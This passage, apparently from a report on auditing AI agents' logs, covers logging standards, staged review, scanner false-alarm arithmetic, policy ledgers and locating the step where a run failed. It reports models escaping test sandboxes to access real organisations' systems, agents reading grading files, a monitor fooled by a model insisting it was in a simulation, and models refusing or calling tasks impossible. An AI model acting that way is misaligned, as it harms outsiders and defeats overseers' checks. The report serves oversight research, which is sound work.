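Even an exact copy of the model's prompt may not contain everything that influenced its decision. To save time, some servers keep the model's intermediate calculations between requests, and these can remain after the agent abandons a line of work and the software rolls the run back. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these leftover calculations changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state after the agent has abandoned a step.

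### Records from outside the agent

Investigators can fill some of these gaps with records from the operating system. Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy, which runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. If a script reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's log shows one command, while the system record shows which files the script read and where it sent them.

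Bühler and colleagues used Codex with three recent models on 77 tasks, running each task three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the final result, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the files used for grading in 7%, and not used the guidance the developers supplied in 17%. Some of this would also be visible in the agent's own log, for example if the agent opened a grading file with an ordinary command. The percentages therefore show what tests of the final result miss, but they don't measure how much the agent's log leaves out.

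In a separate test of malicious instructions and scripts, AgentSpy's general rules detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The monitoring did not significantly slow the agent.

System records are also limited, because they are complete only for the machine that AgentSpy watches and they describe events at a low level. In the office run, the agent would have contacted the mail server to search for Mr Hale's address, reopen the draft and send the email, so a list of the servers it contacted would look much the same for all three steps. The network traffic would include the text of the email, but probably encrypted. The sending tool's log, by contrast, would show directly that an email went out and to whom.

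Whether the tool log or the system record is more useful depends on the agent's tools. The tool log contains most of the information when an agent has narrow tools that run on remote servers. If the agent has a shell, the tool log may contain little more than script names, and the system record becomes much more valuable.

### What reviewers gain from fuller records

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fuller record helps in tracing failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step where it became inevitable. They then tested whether language models could identify both. Some models received the full record and a description of the system, including its prompts, tools and design. Others lacked either the inputs to each step or the system description.

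| What the reviewing model received | Found the responsible component | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline claim is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, which is the relative gain from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. The gain is substantial, but reviewers with full traces still picked the wrong step in 70% of the runs, so missing information explains only part of the difficulty.

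Removing only the system description caused a seven-point drop. This fits the argument that reviewers need the tool definitions, but the description also contained prompts and design documents, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own format on 240 runs, half of which contained planted faults. A program that used their full records traced 98% of the faulty runs to the right step, compared with 17% using a log of tool calls alone and 11% using records modelled on the main existing standard, OpenTelemetry. The test favoured the new format, because its designers also chose the six kinds of fault, and the format has fields for those kinds. Removing fields was more informative. Without the links between each piece of content and its source, accuracy fell from 98% to 48%, a bigger drop than when they removed the approval records or the record of what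 compaction had changed.

### Current practice and the cost of better logs

There is little direct evidence about the quality of deployed agents' logs. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and report 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

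This is indirect evidence, since a program can have a security hole and still keep an excellent log. The number may also include many false alarms. The team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and an automatic filter dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as probably false. Most of the dismissed findings came from a deliberate feature of OpenClaw's design, so the other six projects may have a lower rate of false alarms. Even so, the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier.

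Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They checked whether each document clearly described certain functions:

| Function | Clearly described in |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tools give it access to other systems | 40 of 63 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
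| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

If developers build what they describe, an auditor will often find out what an agent did but struggle to learn whether anyone had authorised it. The review can't show how common this is in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, one person did most of the classification, and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish. Many documents also mentioned a function without explaining it properly. For example, another 38 partly described recovery.

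Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, then writes a signed and hash-chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records the immediate caller but not the whole chain of agents and people behind the request. The same group built Aegis and the scanner, and it acknowledges that independent tests would strengthen its case.

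The storage a log needs depends on the agent's tools. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand recorded events needs about half a megabyte, plus the stored text that the records point to. An agent that works through a browser or a desktop needs more. The screen keeps changing and nobody can retrieve an old view later, so the log has to include screenshots, and a thousand of them take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

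### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into a report. Nian and colleagues describe a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part. Software slightly biases the agents' word choices as they write, according to secret keys, and an auditor with the keys can later detect the pattern.

In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent and recovered much of the order of the agents' contributions. In a harder test, where the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution. The comparison methods scored 0% to 4%.

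The method works only if the pattern is in the text from the start. It identifies who wrote a text but does not recover tool calls, so it cannot show whether an agent followed a rule. In the office case, it would confirm that the agent wrote the email, which nobody disputes, but would not reveal that the agent had opened the customer record.

### Standards

Common formats would make it easier to combine the logs of many tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes raw agent logs as unstructured text without a standard. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is the most established attempt to provide one. It now has conventions for language models and agents that work across frameworks, and some companies have begun to adopt them.

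According to Shah and Kathrotia, OpenTelemetry's records for AI systems include timestamps, the role of each component and an identifier for each tool call. They leave out how trustworthy or sensitive each input was, which constraints compaction dropped, and how many times the agent used an approval. An auditor of the office run could use these records to put the calls in order, but would need other evidence to determine whether anyone had approved the email.

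Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* deals more directly with audits. It requires twelve fields in every record, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, its outcome and a fingerprint of the previous record. Details of a human override and the name of the model are optional. To protect privacy, the draft also allows fingerprints of inputs and outputs in place of the text.

Complete logs can expose private information. A full log of the office run would repeat the fact about the tenant's treatment in the entries for steps 1, 5 and 6, and probably 7, where anyone with access to the logs could read it. But if the firm kept only a fingerprint of the email, an auditor couldn't read the email from the log. The auditor could only use the fingerprint to check whether a copy from elsewhere, such as Mr Hale's inbox, matched what the agent had sent.

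Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission, which means the organisation has not endorsed it. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Another draft submitted to the IETF focuses on linking the user's intention, the delegation of work between agents, the authorisation and the action itself, which Aegis has no way to do.

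### The EU's logging duty

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the start date for this requirement, but the EU has since postponed it. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It changed the dates for the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (summarized in another law firm's article, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Article 12 is in the second.

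According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU's standards bodies have also missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies don't yet have an official European standard for what to log.

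Many agents will fall outside the logging duty in Article 12. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit among its examples of high-risk uses. An agent that emails delivery times for a boiler firm doesn't appear to belong with these, even if it handles medical notes. Because the Act classifies systems by their use rather than their tools, an office agent with a shell and a hundred tools may have no logging duty under Article 12, while a program that only ranks CVs will have one.

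## Choosing which trajectories to read

A company that logs every run soon has more trajectories than its staff can read. Suppose the boiler firm's office agent handles 400 requests per working day, or about 100,000 a year. The firm found one of those runs because Mr Hale complained. It has to search the rest to find out whether the agent has disclosed other tenants' medical details, because the people affected may never complain.

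### Reviewing in stages

Auditors can make such a search practical by reviewing in stages. They first define the set of runs that could contain the behaviour. A fast program then filters the set, for example by searching for certain words or tool calls. A language model reads the runs that pass the filter, and people read whatever the model flags. Each stage takes more work per run than the one before but handles fewer runs.

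For the office agent, the set would be every run since the firm gave the agent access to both the customer records and the mailbox. The filter could keep runs in which the agent opened a customer record and later emailed an address outside the firm. A model would flag any of those emails that seemed to mention someone's health, and an employee would read the flagged ones.

A bad run dropped at one stage never reaches the later ones. If the filter keeps 90% of the bad runs and the model flags 90% of those, employees will see only 81%. Mistakes in defining the set are the hardest to notice, because nobody examines the runs outside it.

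The agent's action space affects the first two stages most. Auditors can define the set correctly only if they know what the agent could do. The filter in the example works because the agent has separate tools for reading records and sending email. If the agent had a shell instead, the filter would have to recognise every command that can send a message.

### Anthropic's two searches

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then checked its own tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises where a model has to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access. Within a day it had found three incidents,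 involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests had known this. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

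The search was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

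Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from training and from helper agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then read the flagged transcripts.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 481 million | |
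| Flagged by the first scan and read by Claude | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Runs in the four serious incidents | 7 | 0.00008% |

The first audit missed an incident because nobody knew the agents' real action space, which the prompts said excluded the internet. Reading an agent's list of tools would not have revealed the mistake, because the list would have looked the same whether the network was open or closed. Anthropic blames its search method, but with a reliable record of which machines could reach the internet, it could have looked up the relevant runs instead of searching for them. Auditors who select runs by what the agents were supposed to be able to do will miss those with misconfigured permissions, which may be the ones that most need reading.

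The second search looked for evidence of access in the transcripts, so it did not depend on anyone's beliefs about access. This made it about 3,400 times as large as the first, but it could still miss some runs, such as those in which a script contacted a server without printing the address.

The second search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four. Known incidents are also likely to be easier to find than average.

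### An incident that showed up in network traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in a different way. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that it ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of the test machines, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They then reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found that agents in 10 runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. They found no evidence of resulting harm.

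The first warning came from general monitoring of network traffic. The actions had started on 25 July, so the transcripts had probably contained evidence of them for up to three days. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test, and has since begun to introduce it. It is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew its agents could reach the internet, because it had given them access so they could download tools. It did not anticipate that they would use this access to target outsiders. Auditors therefore need to know an agent's action space to choose the right runs, but this knowledge does not help if nobody reads the runs until something goes wrong.

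Network records would have been even more useful in Anthropic's case. Its test machines were supposed to be offline, so any connection to the internet would have revealed the misconfiguration. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. But an office agent contacts outside servers all day for legitimate reasons, so an auditor would learn much less from a record of its connections.

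AISI also had few enough runs to review all of them. If it had not, it could have used the first cases it found to choose which runs to read next. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and 9 of the 10 with unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and the remaining case. The other five models had 44 runs in total and no cases, so reviewers short of time could have left those runs until last.

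### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A scanner is a program or model that searches many logs for signs of a given behaviour. How useful its alarms are depends on three numbers. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of runs that contain the behaviour. Recall, *r*, is the share of those runs that the scanner flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless runs that it also flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

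*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 10 of the office agent's 100,000 runs disclose medical details, and a scanner has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 9 of the 10 bad runs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the runs it flags will contain a disclosure.

The same scanner would do much better on a set like AISI's, where 10 of 122 runs were bad. It would flag 9 of the bad runs and about one of the 112 harmless ones, so nearly 90% of its alarms would be real. For the same reason, researchers who test a scanner on data where half the runs are bad will get a far higher share of real alarms than a company will in ordinary use.

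A second stage greatly reduces the number of runs to read. If a stronger model with the same error rates rereads the 1,009 flagged runs, it will flag about 8 bad runs and 10 harmless ones, few enough for an employee to read easily. This estimate assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same kind of email, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

In a very large search, even a tiny false-alarm rate leaves human reviewers with a lot of work. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts it read, they would have had to review 9,200 harmless transcripts to find seven bad runs.

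Giving an agent more tools can increase the number of false alarms because there are more kinds of misuse to look for. Suppose the firm runs 20 scanners, each for a different kind of misuse, such as leaked records, unauthorised refunds or deleted files. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and they err independently, about 18% of harmless runs will trigger at least one scanner (1 − 0.99²⁰). The firm would then have about 18,000 harmless runs flagged a year instead of 1,000.

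Longer runs have a similar effect if a scanner judges each action separately. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, it would flag fewer than 1% of harmless runs with seven actions. One of the runs in Anthropic's incidents had 1,881 actions, and the scanner would flag about 85% of harmless runs of that length. Auditors can reduce these false alarms by requiring several suspicious actions before they read a run, but they may then miss runs with only one, such as the run in which the office agent disclosed the tenant's treatment in a single email.

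Some detectors flag so much that they are useless for choosing which runs to read. Anthropic has classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests from users, and when it tried them on three of its four incidents, each flagged more than 40% of the turns. Many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were attacking simulated targets as instructed. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much legitimate activity.

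### Building a scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how to build a scanner and check that it works. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build the scanner, validate it and use the results. The paper illustrates them with Inspect Scout, a free tool that can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel (AISI, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*). Several evaluators pooled their experience for the paper, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had built similar tools to catch models cheating on tests (CAISI, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*).

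In the paper's main example, models scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity tasks. When researchers read some of the transcripts, they saw that models were refusing to perform key steps. The researchers built a scanner that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in many ways. The researchers then had a language model read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal.

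Dubois and colleagues report that model-based scanners sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of judging it, or describe things that are not in the transcript. They recommend having the scanner cite the relevant lines, which reduces false claims and lets a person check an alarm quickly. They also suggest an "other" category for behaviour the designers did not foresee. This could be especially useful for agents with general-purpose tools, because nobody can list in advance all the ways such tools might be misused.

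Scanners often perform poorly on long transcripts, so the paper recommends splitting them into smaller pieces. In an earlier study from 2025, AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time than whole transcripts at once. Splitting works for a sentence about hospital treatment, which a scanner can recognise in the draft email alone. But it can hide violations that involve several steps. To check a rule such as "do not email an outsider after opening a record with health details", the scanner has to connect two tool calls that may be hundreds of messages apart. The number of such rules grows as agents gain tools, so splitting may help less when auditing agents with many tools.

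That study covered 6,390 transcripts, from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times with the same five tools. Its clearest finding came from simply plotting the lengths of the transcripts, which showed AISI that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. Nearly all the model's messages in them were refusals, which it had typically entered with the tool for submitting answers. It had called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A simple count was enough to reveal this because the tool had only one purpose, whereas AISI would not have learned much from a high number of shell calls.

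The model-based scans in that study cost about £30 per scanner for 90 transcripts, or 33p each. At that price, running one scanner over the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search would have cost about £160 million, and running it over the 9.2 million that passed the first filter would have cost about £3 million. The real costs were probably very different, since prices change and AISI's 90 transcripts came from failed attempts that had used up their whole token allowance. Still, the comparison shows why a large search needs a cheap first stage.

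### Checking that a scanner works

Researchers validate a scanner by comparing its labels with those of people who have read the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing transcripts from every category the scanner uses, including uncertain cases. If the scanner reports only positive cases, people should also read some of the transcripts it did not flag, to find out what it misses.

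The refusal scanner achieved an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 labelled samples. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project supplied the labels. When the team went through the results, it found models that had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and changed the scanner's definition of an indirect refusal to include them. A high score shows that the scanner agrees with the people who labelled the data, but the scanner and the labellers may share a definition that leaves out some cases.

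Simple agreement rates can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Adeniji and colleagues report that their detector for agents re-checking a calculator's result agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (83%). The reviewer found re-checks in only 6 traces, so a detector that labelled every trace negative would have agreed on 75 (93%). Their detector found 4 of the 6 re-checks and reported 12 others that the reviewer rejected, so only a quarter of its positive labels were right.

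People may also disagree about the right labels. Two annotators labelled a random sample of traces without seeing the detector's output, and they agreed about re-checks no better than the detector had agreed with the first reviewer. So some of the detector's apparent errors may come from an unclear definition of re-checking.

For very rare behaviour, reading a random sample of unflagged runs is an inefficient way to measure recall. If auditors read *n* unflagged runs and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the unflagged runs are bad. After reading 300 of the office agent's 99,000 unflagged runs and finding no disclosures, they could still be missing almost 1,000. To show that they had missed no more than 10, they would have to read about 30,000 runs.

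A better way to estimate the scanner's recall is to test it on cases the auditors already know are bad. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic data, or running a broader scanner first to find more real examples. The boiler firm could write 50 realistic runs in which the agent mentions someone's health to an outsider. If the scanner caught 45 of them, its recall would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. This estimate would apply only to disclosures like those the firm had thought of. If the firm then gave its agent a calendar tool, it would need new test cases in which the agent puts health details in an invitation.

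### When an agent's reasoning misleads the scanner

Auditors also have to decide which parts of a transcript the scanner should read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the automated monitors the company uses to review its models' activity after the fact. Anthropic later tested one of these monitors, a language model followed by a second-stage filter, on three of the four incidents.

In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed this reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

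Removing the reasoning would not always help. In another incident, the model eventually recognised that its target was real and wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged the incident, but Anthropic thinks it would probably not have done so without this admission, because the harm was hard to see from the actions alone. Running the scanner both with and without the reasoning could catch both kinds of case, but it would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms. Anthropic's test does not show how many more false alarms to expect, because it covered only runs in which something had gone wrong.

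### Reading once and checking many policies

So far, each search has looked for one kind of behaviour, but a company may have dozens of policies and may want to apply new ones, written after an incident, to old runs. If a model rereads every trajectory for every policy, the amount of text it reads is roughly the number of trajectories times their length times the number of policies. Giving an agent more tools tends to add policies, so a larger action space and longer runs multiply each other's effect on the amount of reading.

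*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. A writer model reads each trajectory once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, to whom and with what result. The writer doesn't see any policies and is instructed to make no judgements. Later, a second model, the reader, receives the ledger and one policy, but not the original trajectory. It decides whether the agent broke the policy and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

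A ledger costs more at first because somebody has to pay for the writing. It becomes cheaper than rereading once the number of policies, *k*, satisfies

*k* > *W* / (*R* − *L*),

where *W* is the cost of writing the ledger, *R* the cost of checking one policy by rereading the trajectory, and *L* the cost of checking one policy with the ledger.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured token use on 300 agent runs, half of which contain a hidden side task. Rereading a trajectory took about 30,100 tokens per policy, while checking a ledger took about 2,100. Writing the ledger and checking one policy took 34,000 tokens, so the writing alone took about 31,900. The formula gives 31,900 / (30,100 − 2,100), or about 1.14, so the ledger uses fewer tokens in total from the second policy onwards. The table shows the tokens used per run for different numbers of policies, calculated from these figures.

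| Policies checked | Tokens with rereading | Tokens with a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,100 | 34,000 |
| 2 | 60,200 | 36,100 |
| 8 | 240,800 | 48,700 |
| 100 | 3,010,000 | 241,900 |

With a ledger, the total work is no longer proportional to the length of the run times the number of policies. If the runs were twice as long, rereading them for 100 policies would take twice as much work. If the ledgers stayed the same length, only the work of writing them would double, and the total would rise by about 13%. But the ledgers would then have to leave out more of each run.

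The saving in tokens depends on the policies arriving at different times. When the researchers put ten policies into a single request, rereading used about as many tokens as ledgers did and was about as accurate. They also counted all tokens equally, although companies usually pay more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the comparison somewhat understates what ledgers cost.

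Ledgers can also make the checks more accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a run that broke a policy gets a higher suspicion score than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On policies that require combining several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a model with 12 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.777 when it read ledgers and 0.706 when it reread the trajectories. A model with 31 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.713 when it reread the trajectories.

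Most of this advantage came from one policy, the ban on emailing recipients whom the user had not mentioned. The small model scored 0.840 on it with ledgers and 0.591 by rereading. The two methods' scores were much closer on the other three policies of this kind. Both models are far smaller than the best current ones, which may gain less from a summary.

These scores are too low for a company to act on the reader's verdict alone. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of compliant runs, the small model with ledgers caught 60% of the violations of the combined-fact policies, while the larger model caught 45% by rereading. If the office agent's runs gave the same rates, the firm would get about 10,000 false alarms and find 6 of its 10 bad runs. A ledger check is therefore better suited to an early stage of review than to the final one.

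A simple script may be enough for policies about a single action. When the logs recorded the arguments of each tool call, a script that listed the calls with their recipients, amounts and files gave the reader slightly better evidence than a ledger did, at a lower cost. The script did no better than chance on policies that required counting or adding across several calls, such as a limit on the total amount charged or refunded. It works best for agents with narrow tools, because each call shows fairly clearly what it does.

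Ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long outputs. In a separate set of runs where agents operated a computer, the small model scored 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 by rereading. The ledgers had left out the decisive details, which were in the file contents and command output that made up most of each log. Agents with a shell or a browser are likely to produce a lot of such output, so the runs where ledgers save the most reading may also be the ones where they omit the most evidence.

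They also did worse than rereading on two policies that depended on what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action. One banned sending a person's private information to anyone else, which is the policy the boiler firm would need. A ledger of the office run might record that the agent emailed Mr Hale about a delivery to 14 Mill Lane but omit the sentence about the hospital. Every later check of that ledger for disclosed health details would then miss the violation.

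Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original trajectories and having a person read them before any serious decision. They did not test ledgers on agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. The effect of Mythos 5's reasoning on Anthropic's monitor suggests that a writer could also repeat an agent's mistaken account of its situation as fact, even if the agent did not intend to deceive.

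## Finding the step that went wrong

An auditor who has found a bad run still has to work out where it went wrong, because the right fix depends on it. The boiler firm could hide medical notes from its agent if the trouble began with the tenant's record, rewrite its guidance page if it began with the guidance, or have an employee approve each email if it began with the writing of the email.

### The critical step

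Researchers usually look for the critical step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formal test for it. The test keeps everything before a mistaken action, replaces that action with a correct one and lets the rest of the run change accordingly. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. The critical step is the one with the earliest decisive mistake.

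In the office run, the agent could have left out the sentence about the hospital at step 5, deleted it when it reopened the draft at step 6, or held the email back at step 7. Any of these would have protected the tenant, so the critical step is the earliest, step 5. The guidance page from step 2 may have prompted the sentence, but opening it was reasonable, so step 2 wasn't a mistake.

The test's weak point is Zhang and colleagues' assumption that, after the correction, the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any early slip decisive, because all the later mistakes disappear too. But if the later mistakes stay in place, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no critical step, since correcting one leaves the other. In practice, annotators read the log and judge which mistake caused the failure, without rerunning the agent.

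*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) describes a run in which the critical step differs from the first error. A customer asked an airline's agent to move two flights and then look into upgrading to business class on a $200 budget. At step 9, the agent ignored the customer's preferred flight times but still found a suitable flight. At step 13, it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin for every flight in a booking.

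The booking system then charged $725 for both flights in business class, more than the customer's gift card held. The agent treated the payment method as the problem, tried others and eventually handed the customer over to a person. The critical step is step 25. An auditor who stopped at the first error would have blamed step 9, and one who worked back from the end would have reached the failed payments first.

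Most failed runs contain many errors besides the critical one. Qi and colleagues had three annotators review 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. The annotators found 381 local errors, about 7.6 per run, so more than a quarter of the steps contained one. Only one error per run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (62%), while 104 (31%) persisted to the end and 22 (7%) stayed uncorrected but had no effect.

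An error counted only if all three annotators marked it, so the true number is probably higher. The percentages are rough because the annotators' agreement was 0.54 on which steps contained errors and 0.38 on what happened to those errors, where 1 would be perfect.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues also created Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the critical steps, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

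The team then tested three ways for a language model, GPT-4o, to find the step. In the whole-log method, the model reads everything and picks a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels as the decisive mistake. In the halving method, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

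The table shows how often each method found the exact step that went wrong when the model did not know the correct answer to the agents' task. The short runs had at most 10 steps and came from teams of agents assembled by a program. The long runs had up to 130 steps and came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Tokens per long run |
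|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | |

None of the three methods beat a random guess on the short runs, and all three had close to 0% accuracy on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Longer logs cause a different problem for each method. When the model reads the whole log at once, it has to pick one step out of a long text. When it checks one step at a time, it has to avoid a false alarm on every step before the error. If it also rereads everything before each step, a run of *n* steps with *m* tokens each takes about *mn*²/2 tokens, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the tokens. With halving, a log of 128 steps requires seven correct decisions in a row. If each is right 80% of the time, the model will reach the right step in only 21% of runs, compared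 with 51% for a log of eight steps.

An approximate answer may be enough to direct a human reader. On the long runs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the faulty step 43% of the time. A person could read 11 steps instead of the entire log, but more often than not the faulty step would be outside those 11.

Newer models do much better. Qi and colleagues gave the whole log to seven models from 2025 and 2026, and the models found the exact step in 29% to 47% of the short runs and 12% to 28% of the long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the long runs, where it was about eight times as accurate as GPT-4o had been with the same method.

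The most recent improvement on Who&When is from October 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread from step to step before choosing the step that went wrong. They beat the previous best result by 4.40 percentage points on the short runs and by 3.45 on the long ones, a difference of only two runs out of 58.

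The step-by-step method has also lost its advantage. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) repeated the three searches on failed web research with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the step-by-step search was the least accurate with every model. With GPT-5.5, it found the exact step in 31% of runs, compared with 38% for the whole-log search and 39% for halving. It also used about 859,000 input tokens per run, compared with 69,000 for the whole-log search. It may be less accurate because a capable model detects more of the harmless early errors, and the search stops at the first error the model classes as serious.

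### How TrajDebug follows errors through a run

Qi and colleagues designed TrajDebug to distinguish the critical error from other errors by checking what happened to each one. It first summarises every step at three lengths. When it examines a step, it reads that step and its neighbours in detail, and shorter summaries of more distant steps.

TrajDebug reports an error only if it can quote, word for word, both the mistaken statement or action and the passage it conflicts with. That passage can come from the user's instructions, an earlier result or another part of the same step. At step 25 of the airline run, the two quotes were the offer to upgrade one flight and the rule that all flights must have the same cabin.

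It then groups errors that conflict with the same thing. In the airline run, it found 15 errors in 9 groups. One group contained steps 25, 27 and 31, which all broke the cabin rule.

For each group, TrajDebug checks whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error affected the outcome. It counts an error as affecting the outcome if it caused an irreversible change, if it still shows in later steps or the final result, or if the agent needed more than half the run to correct it. TrajDebug drops all other errors, whether or not the agent corrected them. A model then compares the remaining groups and chooses the one that best explains the failure. In the airline run, four groups remained, and the model chose step 25, as the human annotators had.

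Requiring two quotations makes it harder for the model to invent errors, but it could also cause TrajDebug to miss the mistake in the office run. The email was consistent with both the employee's request and the guidance page, so if the agent's instructions did not include a privacy rule, TrajDebug might find nothing in the log that contradicts the sentence about the hospital. An auditor could reduce this risk by adding the firm's policies to TrajDebug's input.

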